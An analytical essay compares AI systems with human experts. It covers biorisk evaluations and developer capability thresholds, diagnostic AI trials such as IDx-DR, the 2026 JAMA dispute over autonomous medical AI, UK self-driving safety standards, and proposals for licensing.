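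For *Forecasting LLM-Enabled Biorisk and the Efficacy of Safeguards* (Williams, Righetti and colleagues, 2025), the Forecasting Research Institute surveyed 46 experts in biology or biosecurity and 22 "superforecasters", people with a record of accurate predictions. It asked when AI would match the best of five teams of virologists on the Virology Capabilities Test (VCT). Most expected this after 2030, but OpenAI's o3 had done it by April 2025, according to the institute's *Forecasting biosecurity risks from large language models and the efficacy of safeguards*.

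The median expert had put the chance of a human-caused epidemic with more than 100,000 deaths at 0.3% a year, rising to 1.5% if AI matched the top team on the VCT. If the experts meant this, such a result should have made them much more worried in 2025. But the 1.5% estimate depends on how closely VCT scores reflect the practical help AI can give.

The institute's second survey suggests that experts overestimate that help. In *How Well Did Superforecasters and Experts Predict Wet Lab Skill Uplift*, Parry, Williams and colleagues asked 77 people to predict the main result of Hong's trial.

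| Median prediction | Success without AI | Success with AI |
|---|---|---|
| 17 virologists | 30% | 40% |
| 30 superforecasters | 8% | 16% |
| All 77, including 30 biosecurity experts | 12% | 27% |
| Actual result | 6.6% | 5.2% |

The virologists overestimated how well beginners would do even without AI. They may have forgotten how hard the work was before they learned it. Only 17 virologists made predictions, and their predictions did not differ significantly from everyone else's, so this is weak evidence that virologists are worse than other forecasters. The result does show that knowing how to do a job is not enough to predict how much a model would help a beginner do it.

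Sixty-five people answered again after learning the result, and their median estimate of the chance of a major human-caused outbreak in 2028 fell from 0.3% to 0.2%. They still expected AI to become more useful, predicting that 7% of people with AI would succeed if the trial were repeated in 2026, and 11% if it were repeated in 2030.

### How developers rule a risk in or out

Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Mythos 5.1, published in September, compares the model with experts using two thresholds for chemical and biological weapons. A model meets the lower threshold if it could significantly help people with basic technical training make a known weapon. It meets the higher one if it could replace the few world-leading specialists a team would need to develop a new weapon.

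For the lower threshold, Anthropic considers a VCT score notable if it reaches the experts' average of 22.1%. Mythos 5.1 scored 58%. It also passed the marks Anthropic had set for two longer virology tasks, though it did poorly on a third kind of test. Anthropic says it is hard to be certain that the model crosses the lower threshold, but applies safeguards as if it does. This is a sensible use of parity, because outscoring the experts triggers precautions without proof that the model is dangerous. In 2025, Ho and Berg judged a similar decision about Claude Opus 4 largely justified, although they thought the evidence that models could help amateurs was not strong.

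Once every leading model scores far above the expert average, however, the VCT is little help in judging whether a model has reached the higher threshold. Small differences between models' scores are not informative either. Claude Opus 5 scored lower than Mythos 5 on the updated version of the test (55% against 59%) but higher on the older version (59% against 56%).

Anthropic therefore relied mainly on people for its judgment about the higher threshold. Specialists worked with Mythos 5.1 on harmful scenarios and rated its help from 0 to 4, where 4 means rare insights comparable to a world-leading expert's. The biologists' median rating was 2. Two of the chemists thought the model was comparable to a knowledgeable expert, but a third gave it 0, meaning it offered nothing useful beyond textbooks or a simple web search. Nobody gave it a 4, and Anthropic concluded that the model does not cross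 the higher threshold.

*Review of the CB risk determination*, an outside assessment, agrees with this conclusion but notes that it may rest on fewer than ten experts. If one in five qualified experts would have given the model a 4, a panel of nine would include none of them 13% of the time. The review also objects that Anthropic disclosed no independent assessment of these risks. Anthropic's other reasons depend less on the ratings. Experts found that the model rarely produced new ideas, judged strategy poorly, and made mistakes that only a knowledgeable user would catch.

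One exercise was more concerning. Five teams, each with a PhD biologist and an expert in using language models, planned a defence against an imaginary crop disease. Two of the biologists specialised in plant disease and three were generalists. The specialists' teams scored slightly higher, but graders could not reliably tell the two kinds of team apart, and the best generalist team beat one of the specialist teams on every measure. Anthropic agrees with the organisers that the generalists largely overcame their lack of expertise. With only five teams, this could be a false alarm. All the teams had the model, so the exercise also can't show how much it helped the generalists.

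Another test uses a much larger baseline of 57 people with experience of machine learning in biology. They had two to three hours for a sequence-design task, while the model had a two-hour limit on using tools and a limit on how much text it could process. The outside reviewers estimate that the people had two to ten times as many resources as the model. This difference would be unfair to the model in a medical comparison, but here it could also make a dangerous model look safe. The reviewers therefore want Anthropic to show how the model's score changes when it gets more resources.

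The choice of expert matters as much as the number. *Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs* (2025), an OpenAI paper, counts anyone with a relevant PhD and at least a year of laboratory work as an expert. Few of these people would meet Anthropic's standard of a world-leading specialist. AI Frontiers' *AIs Are Disseminating Expert-Level Virology Skills* argues that some companies now set their thresholds so high that real virologists would fall below them, although their skills are enough to cause serious harm. This criticism would apply to Anthropic if it had only its higher threshold, but its lower threshold already requires safeguards for models with less expertise. A developer could mistakenly treat a model as safe because it falls short of the world's best experts.

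A threshold can also describe what a model can do without comparing it to experts. In OpenAI's *Path to Astra*, a model reaches the "Critical" level for cybersecurity if, for example, it can find and exploit unknown flaws in many well-protected real systems without human help. A weak human comparison group cannot distort this threshold. But OpenAI still relies partly on experts to judge whether a model has reached it, and a model that fails in testing might succeed with better tools or more time.

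## Which standard an AI system should have to meet

An AI system may diagnose better than the average doctor but worse than a good specialist. A system that is worse than both may still help people who would otherwise see nobody. Regulators therefore have to decide what a system must match before its developer can release it. The choice matters most for systems that work without a doctor reviewing each case. Doctors and regulators argued about these systems through much of 2026.

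### Six standards

Many parity claims compare the system with the average practitioner. Most patients can't choose the best doctor, so a system that beats the average one would improve care for a typical patient. A regulator who requires more leaves that patient with the average doctor until a system meets the higher standard. To apply the average-practitioner standard, researchers need a representative sample of practitioners working under normal conditions, so testing two volunteers isn't enough. The average includes tired and careless practitioners, and a system that beats it may still be worse for patients who already have a good doctor.

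Another standard is the care a patient would otherwise receive, which is often none. It is appealing because it measures the difference the system makes. A system that finds 60% of cases is poor compared with a specialist but much better than no examination. The best evidence would be a trial that offers the system to some people and leaves others with the usual arrangements. *Active Learning Under Expert-Budget Constraints* cites one such trial, ACCESS, in which an autonomous AI system raised the share of young people with diabetes who completed eye screening to 100%. But a system that meets this standard in a remote clinic could fail it in a city hospital, and some people who could have seen a doctor will use the system instead.

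The argument for requiring an AI system to be as skilled as a competent specialist is that patients rely on a diagnosis whoever makes it. Medical boards don't license unskilled surgeons just because a bad operation is sometimes better than none. To set this standard, researchers would have to test several specialists on cases in their own field, with the time and references they normally have.

Some people would compare the system with the best available team of doctor and AI. If a doctor using the system does better than the system alone, patients lose that benefit when the system is released alone. Showing this takes a trial that compares doctors alone, the system alone, and doctors using the system. On tasks where the AI is stronger than doctors, however, teams in past experiments have tended to do worse than the AI alone, so the best option for those tasks may be to use the AI without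 a doctor.

A regulator can also set a fixed threshold, such as detecting 85% of cases. The threshold doesn't depend on which doctors a researcher recruits, and a developer can't adjust it after seeing the results. It requires a trustworthy reference standard and a good reason for choosing that number.

The most demanding standard is better patient outcomes. It measures what patients care about, and it catches errors that doctors and the system share. Showing that a system meets it can require very large trials. If treatment failed in 4% of patients and a system prevented one in ten of those failures, investigators would need about 36,000 patients in each group for an 80% chance of detecting the improvement.

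### One system against all six

IDx-DR, which checks retinal photographs for diabetic eye disease, was the first autonomous diagnostic AI system the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) authorised in any field of medicine. The evidence came from a trial with a fixed threshold, described in *Pivotal trial of an autonomous AI-based diagnostic system* (Abràmoff, Lavin and colleagues, 2018).

The trial enrolled 900 people with diabetes at ten primary care sites. Clinic staff who had never photographed an eye took the pictures the system used, after four hours of training. Specialist photographers then took wider, three-dimensional pictures of the same eyes, and three expert readers graded those by majority vote. The reference standard was therefore based on more information than the system had.

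To succeed, the trial had to rule out a sensitivity below 75% and a specificity below 77.5%. The investigators also set targets of 85% for sensitivity and 82.5% for specificity. The system achieved a sensitivity of 87.2% (95% interval 81.8% to 91.2%) and a specificity of 90.7% (88.3% to 92.7%). Abràmoff and colleagues say that it exceeded its targets. The whole interval for specificity is above the target, but the interval for sensitivity extends below 85%. The trial is therefore convincing evidence that the system finds more than 75% of cases, but not that it finds more than 85%.

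The company that makes IDx-DR funded the trial, but an outside contractor held the locked system so that the company couldn't alter it. The trial also showed why a threshold has to apply to performance in real clinics, since an almost identical system had reached a sensitivity of 97% on a laboratory dataset, ten points higher than IDx-DR did in the trial.

No doctors competed against IDx-DR, but there is enough evidence from elsewhere to compare it roughly with most of the six standards.

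| Standard | Available evidence | Does IDx-DR meet it? |
|---|---|---|
| Average practitioner | Ophthalmologists had sensitivities of 33%, 34% and 73% in three earlier studies | Probably |
| Care otherwise received | Fewer than half of people with diabetes keep to the recommended schedule of eye examinations | Yes, if the people it flags get treated |
| Competent specialist | Krause's three retina specialists had sensitivities of 74% to 82% and specificities of about 99% | More sensitive, less specific |
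| Best human–AI team | The trial did not test one | Unknown |
| Fixed threshold | Minimums of 75% and 77.5% | Yes |
| Better patient outcomes | The trial did not follow patients' eyesight | Unknown |

These studies used different patients and images, so small differences between them mean little, but the case based on existing care is still strong. Suppose 100 people have disease that needs attention. If half of them go for an eye examination and the ophthalmologist finds 73% of cases, 36 or 37 people get a diagnosis. If all 100 have their eyes photographed at a routine clinic visit, IDx-DR would flag about 87. Those people still have to see an eye doctor, and if only half of them go, about 44 will be seen. That is slightly more than 37, but fewer than the 50 a perfect ophthalmologist would have diagnosed if half of the original 100 had gone for an examination. Most of the benefit therefore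 depends on getting people to the second appointment, which an accuracy threshold doesn't cover.

A fixed threshold is also only as reliable as the reference standard used to measure performance. *The Role of Artificial Intelligence in the Diagnosis and Management* describes a study of IDx-DR in Dutch diabetes care in which three retina specialists graded images under two sets of criteria. The system's sensitivity was 91% under the first set and 68% under the second, so it would have met the American trial's 75% minimum under only the first.

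### Careful drivers and safer railways

British law combines two of these standards for self-driving vehicles. The *Automated Vehicles Act 2024* requires the government to write safety principles aimed at ensuring that authorised vehicles are at least as safe as "careful and competent human drivers" and that their use makes Britain's roads safer than they would otherwise be. The principles take effect only if both Houses of Parliament approve them.

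The government published a draft in June 2026 in the consultation *Automated vehicles* (2026). It describes three standards that the Law Commissions, which advise on legal reform, had considered: a competent and careful driver, a driver who never causes an accident through their own fault, and the average driver. Everyone who responded to the Commissions agreed that the vehicles should be safer than human drivers in general, but they disagreed about how much safer.

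"Careful and competent" is a higher standard than "average", because the average includes drivers who are drunk, distracted or exhausted. The draft applies the same standard to the data, so any comparison with human drivers should use British drivers who are unimpaired, attentive and law-abiding, in similar places and circumstances. A medical equivalent would exclude most of the baselines in which doctors worked from memory or outside their field.

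The government decided against a numerical target, partly because early fleets will be too small to show whether they meet one. If careful drivers caused one serious crash in every 10 million miles, a fleet would have to drive about 30 million miles without a serious crash to show, by the rule of three, that it was no worse. Examiners will instead look for behaviour such as anticipating hazards and adapting to the weather. The Dutch vehicle authority is considering a similar approach, and defines a careful and competent driver as one good enough to enter the training programme for driving examiners.

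Testing behaviour lets regulators decide before a vehicle has driven millions of miles, but it relies on the government's assumption that vehicles which behave like careful drivers will also make the roads safer. A vehicle could pass every behavioural test and still make mistakes no person would, or make travel so convenient that extra traffic causes more crashes. The Act's second aim covers both possibilities, and the government must report on the vehicles' performance every year.

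French railways have a rule, GAMAB (*globalement au moins aussi bon*, "overall at least as good"), that is close to the Act's second aim. It requires a new system to be at least as safe overall as a comparable existing one. Engineers may therefore accept a new risk in one place if they remove at least as much risk elsewhere.

To apply such a rule, engineers have to know how safe the old system is. Railways keep records of collisions and derailments, but medicine has no similar record of wrong diagnoses. "We know it's high, but we don't know exactly how high," the bioethicist Ezekiel Emanuel said of the rate of wrong diagnoses (Southwick 2026, *Ezekiel Emanuel*). Anyone comparing an AI system with existing care would often have to measure that care first.

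### The dispute in JAMA

Emanuel was being interviewed about *Will Autonomous AI Exceed AI-Aided Physicians as the Best Medical Care?*, an essay that he, Abe Baker-Butler, Neal Khosla and Vinod Khosla published in the medical journal *JAMA* in August 2026. They argue that generative AI already rivals or outperforms doctors at five tasks: gathering information from patients, listing possible diagnoses, choosing tests, prescribing treatment that follows guidelines, and managing chronic disease. They expect the gap to grow as AI improves and doctors who rely on it lose skill. They say that once AI alone is consistently better than doctors alone, having a doctor check its work will probably make care worse. They predict that autonomous AI will be ready for some real medical work, perhaps a lot of it, by 2030.

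Neal Khosla and his father, Vinod Khosla, who co-wrote the paper, could profit if its argument is right. Neal runs Curai Health, which provides primary care online, and Vinod is an investor in both Curai and OpenAI. This is a reason to check the paper's choice of evidence, but it doesn't make the evidence wrong. Their main opponent, the American Medical Association (AMA), also has an interest in the outcome because it represents the doctors whose work is at stake. In June it adopted a policy that AI should be an assistive tool and not make decisions autonomously.

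Much of the essay's evidence comes from simulated patients or written cases, as its authors acknowledge. Medical Economics' *When will human physicians start dragging down AI in health care?* (2026) lists several of the studies, including Microsoft's first comparison, in which the doctors had no references. A 2023 randomized trial is more persuasive because it involved real treatment. Patients with type 2 diabetes who adjusted their insulin with a voice-based AI system reached the right dose in a median of 15 days, compared with more than 56 days under standard care. However, adjusting insulin is an unusually favourable task for AI because blood sugar readings soon show whether a dose was right.

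John Whyte, the AMA's chief executive, replied that medicine "is not a collection of tasks", according to The Medical Republic's *JAMA editors hallucinating, not AI*. He also asked Owens (2026), in *Doctors argue their role in the age of AI*, whether anyone with chest pain would want a language model to treat them in an emergency department. That question doesn't settle much, since what people want may change if the evidence does. His point about tasks is better, because a system could be good at all five tasks and still fail at combining them for one patient over several months.

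In *Insights from Sumant Ranji, MD*, the physician makes the more precise objection that the question is whether patients fare better, which most of the studies supporting the essay can't answer. He draws on decades of attempts to improve hospital care, in which hospitals often got better at things they could measure, such as following a guideline, without patients doing any better. He also cites a randomized trial in Kenyan primary care clinics in which a language model improved the documentation of diagnoses and treatment plans but did not reduce treatment failures.

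This objection is sound, but it applies to doctors too. Medical boards infer a new doctor's competence from examinations and years of supervised work, without asking for proof that the doctor's patients live longer. If regulators ask for outcome trials only for software, they need a reason to think the same inference fails for software. A good reason is that people who pass medical examinations also have ordinary human abilities that the examinations never test, such as noticing that a patient has stopped making sense. A model may pass with a higher score and lack some of these abilities.

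### Real patients and second opinions

Robert Wachter, a physician who has written a book about AI in healthcare, agrees with more of the essay than the AMA does. He accepts that AI will often outperform doctors once somebody has organised the facts, and that doctors may sometimes get in the way. His book predicts that doctors aided by AI will provide the best care and care from AI alone will be medicine's "economy class".

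Wachter's reply to the essay compares doctors with a hotel doorman. A hotel that replaces its doorman with an automatic door may discover too late that he did more than open the door. *Straw Men and Doormen, Revisited* (Wachter, 2026) includes an answer from Emanuel and Baker-Butler, who say the analogy fails because keeping a doorman doesn't kill anyone, whereas doctors make many deadly mistakes. They are right that the comparison must include those mistakes. But they haven't shown that the doctor's other contributions are small, and studies that score only diagnosis and treatment can't show that.

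They also disagree about whether patients can give an AI system the information it needs. Wachter cites the British experiment by Bean and colleagues, in which people who used chatbots did no better at identifying conditions than people who used other sources. Emanuel and Baker-Butler object that the participants were describing somebody else's illness. They argue that a person who had the worst headache of their life would say so, while a participant reading about it might type only "bad headache".

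This is a fair criticism of the experiment, but it doesn't fully explain the chatbots' poor results. Real patients also leave out details they don't know are important, and some participants failed to pick the right condition even after the chatbot had named it. Emanuel and Baker-Butler's main counterexample also used artificial patients. In 159 simulated consultations with actors, physicians judged that Google's AMIE system drew out the patient's complaint well in 97% of cases and that doctors did so in 50%. In the more recent telehealth comparison with video and speech, doctors took more thorough histories than the AI system.

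Their other counterexample is much stronger because it used 461 real visits to an urgent-care service. An AI system questioned each patient online and recommended treatment, and a physician with access to that recommendation made the final one. The two recommendations differed in 199 visits. According to Sensible Medicine's *Artificial Intelligence in Clinical Medicine*, one of them was inadequate or potentially harmful in 111 of those visits, the physician's in 71 and the AI's in 40.

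This supports the essay's claim about the net effect, since following the AI every time would have meant 31 fewer poor recommendations. But it also shows why people want review, because the physician's recommendation was better than the AI's in 40 visits. Somebody who could tell which was better would have avoided nearly all 111. The doctors had access to the AI's recommendations but may not have read them, so the study may partly have compared the AI with doctors who had ignored it. The service also dealt with common acute complaints, and experts judged the recommendations rather than patient outcomes. The researchers concluded only that such a tool could improve doctors' decisions.

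Emanuel told Southwick that if AI is right 99.9% of the time, doctors who correct it can introduce errors of their own. The arithmetic supports this at that level of accuracy. In 100,000 cases, the system would make 100 errors. A reviewer who corrected half of them would reduce the total only if they wrongly overruled fewer than 50 of the 99,900 correct answers, or about one in 2,000. If the system were right 90% of the time, the same reviewer would reduce the total as long as they wrongly overruled fewer than one in 18 correct answers.

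At least for urgent care, the 40 poor recommendations suggest that 99.9% accuracy is still some way off. Even with a very accurate system, a clinic could keep a reviewer but limit what they can do. A reviewer who may only pause a treatment and order a test can't replace a right prescription with a wrong one, although the delay may still harm the patient. The clinic could also require review only for drugs or diagnoses where a mistake would be severe. The essay's argument applies best when a doctor can overrule any of the system's decisions.

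Access could matter more than either side's view of the ideal doctor. If Wachter is right about economy class, insurers could give poor patients the machine because it is cheap, while wealthier patients keep a doctor who uses AI. The machine might still be an improvement for someone who now waits months for an appointment. If the essay is right, the wealthier patients would be paying extra for worse decisions. A trial comparing the machine with the best human–AI team would test which view is right, but a trial comparing it with the care poor patients now receive could favour the machine in either case.

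### Who holds the licence

Wachter and Emanuel disagree about how good autonomous AI will be, but with Bergman they proposed in *JAMA* that regulators license AI systems to see patients on their own. They define such systems as ones that make diagnoses, treatment recommendations and triage decisions "without clinician review of each case", as quoted in a critic's account, Hurroz's *Six Reasons We Are Not Ready for Autonomous AI Doctors*.

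In August 2026 the FDA published a discussion paper on medical devices that use generative AI. It describes a possible "competency assessment" loosely modelled on how doctors train and qualify. Developers would first test a device on benchmarks and then confirm the results in clinical use. Crowell & Moring's *FDA Seeks Input for Regulating GenAI-Powered Medical Devices* says the FDA might also grade devices by how autonomously they act and how much harm a wrong output could do. The discussion paper is non-binding, and the FDA is seeking comments on it.

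An advantage of licensing is that oversight continues after the first test. A board can limit a new doctor's duties, watch the results and withdraw the licence. But a single model could be used with millions of patients a year, compared with a few thousand for a doctor, and an update could change it overnight, much faster than a doctor changes. A software licence would therefore have to specify the version it covers and how much the developer may change before the software must qualify again.

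A bill can also set a demanding standard but require little evidence that a system meets it. Nonalgorithmic's *Who answers when the machine holds the license?* (2026) describes a model law from the Cicero Institute, an American policy group, that would let companies provide care through fully autonomous AI. To earn a full licence, a system must perform at least as well as "a reasonably prudent human healthcare provider". But it can first treat patients for two years on a provisional licence. If the state doesn't decide within 90 days, the company gets the provisional licence automatically on its own sworn statement. Idaho and Iowa considered earlier versions this year and did not pass them.

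Nonalgorithmic contrasts this with a framework that the AMA published in October. The AMA would authorise an AI system for a defined clinical function, based on evidence, without treating it as a provider. This is more permissive than its June policy seemed to be, because it sets conditions under which AI can take on clinical functions. It also fits the evidence better than a general licence would, because reading retinas well does not show that a system can assess chest pain.

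UVA Research News' *The Crucial Responsibilities Doctors Must Never Offshore to AI* (2026) describes an article by the physicians Parsons and Rodman, who argue that doctors must remain accountable for treatment however accurate AI becomes. They say somebody has to weigh a patient's circumstances, accept the risk and answer for the result, which software can't do.

That is a strong argument for holding some person or company accountable, but a weaker one for choosing the doctor who checks the output. Stanford legal scholar Michelle Mello has asked whether it is fair to sue a physician who trusted a system that had been right the last 20 times, according to Health Populi's *Dr. Wachter Bets on A Giant Leap for AI in Health Care* (2026). A doctor who approves hundreds of outputs a day is unlikely to catch a rare mistake. In a liability brief that Nonalgorithmic also describes, the AMA proposes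 dividing responsibility by each party's authority, information and ability to prevent harm. Developers would then be responsible for the AI's design, health systems for how they use the AI, and doctors for judgments they can really make.

### Should machines have to be better than people?

One reason to demand more of a machine than of a doctor is that it can repeat the same mistake everywhere it is used. A stricter accuracy standard only partly addresses this, because a system that makes half as many errors as a doctor can still repeat one of them a thousand times. It would help more to release the system in a few places first, monitor the results and keep the power to withdraw it. But those measures come too late when a mistake stays hidden for years or does permanent damage, as a missed cancer can. It makes sense to ask for a larger margin of safety before release in those cases.

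Another reason to require more of an AI system than of a doctor is that nobody may be liable for its errors. A patient injured by a doctor can sue or complain to a medical board. If nobody is liable for the software, the same injury leaves the patient worse off, and the developer has less reason to prevent it. Raising the accuracy standard would reduce the number of injured patients but would not help those who are still injured. Making the developer liable addresses the problem directly and is feasible for at least some systems. IDx-DR's maker accepts liability by contract, though *Artificial intelligence in retinal care* calls this exceptional.

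The public may also insist on a higher standard. Emanuel told Southwick that people forgive a death caused by a human more readily than one caused by a machine. A survey cited in the British consultation on self-driving vehicles found that a standard above "careful and competent" could significantly increase support for them. If a few early deaths would turn people against a technology that saves lives, a stricter standard might save more lives in the end. But regulators could use this reasoning to justify almost any delay, so they would need evidence that people would react this way.

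Delay can also harm patients, and the British government gave this as a reason for not setting the standard higher. Suppose current care seriously harms 1,000 patients a year and an available system would harm 900. A regulator who insists on 500 might have to wait three years for a better system, and 300 more patients would be harmed in the meantime. Waiting would reduce total harm only if early release delayed the better system by more than nine months, since each year of that delay would harm 400 more patients. A developer that can already sell its product may well work less urgently on a better one. It may also learn from real use and improve faster, in which case waiting would be worse throughout.

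These figures assume that the regulator knows the system would harm 900 people and not 1,200. A regulator usually can't know this from simulated cases alone, so it is reasonable to allow for the uncertainty by requiring the system to beat current care by a margin. That reason for a higher standard weakens once trials have measured the harm in real clinics.

The decision should also depend on how good existing care is. A regulator could authorise a moderately accurate eye-screening system for clinics whose patients rarely see an ophthalmologist, and refuse it where most patients do see one. For a service that already works well, such as a screening programme with two skilled readers, it could require the system to achieve at least the same results. It is difficult in practice to limit a system to the places where it improves care, because a hospital that already has specialists may also want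 it to save money.
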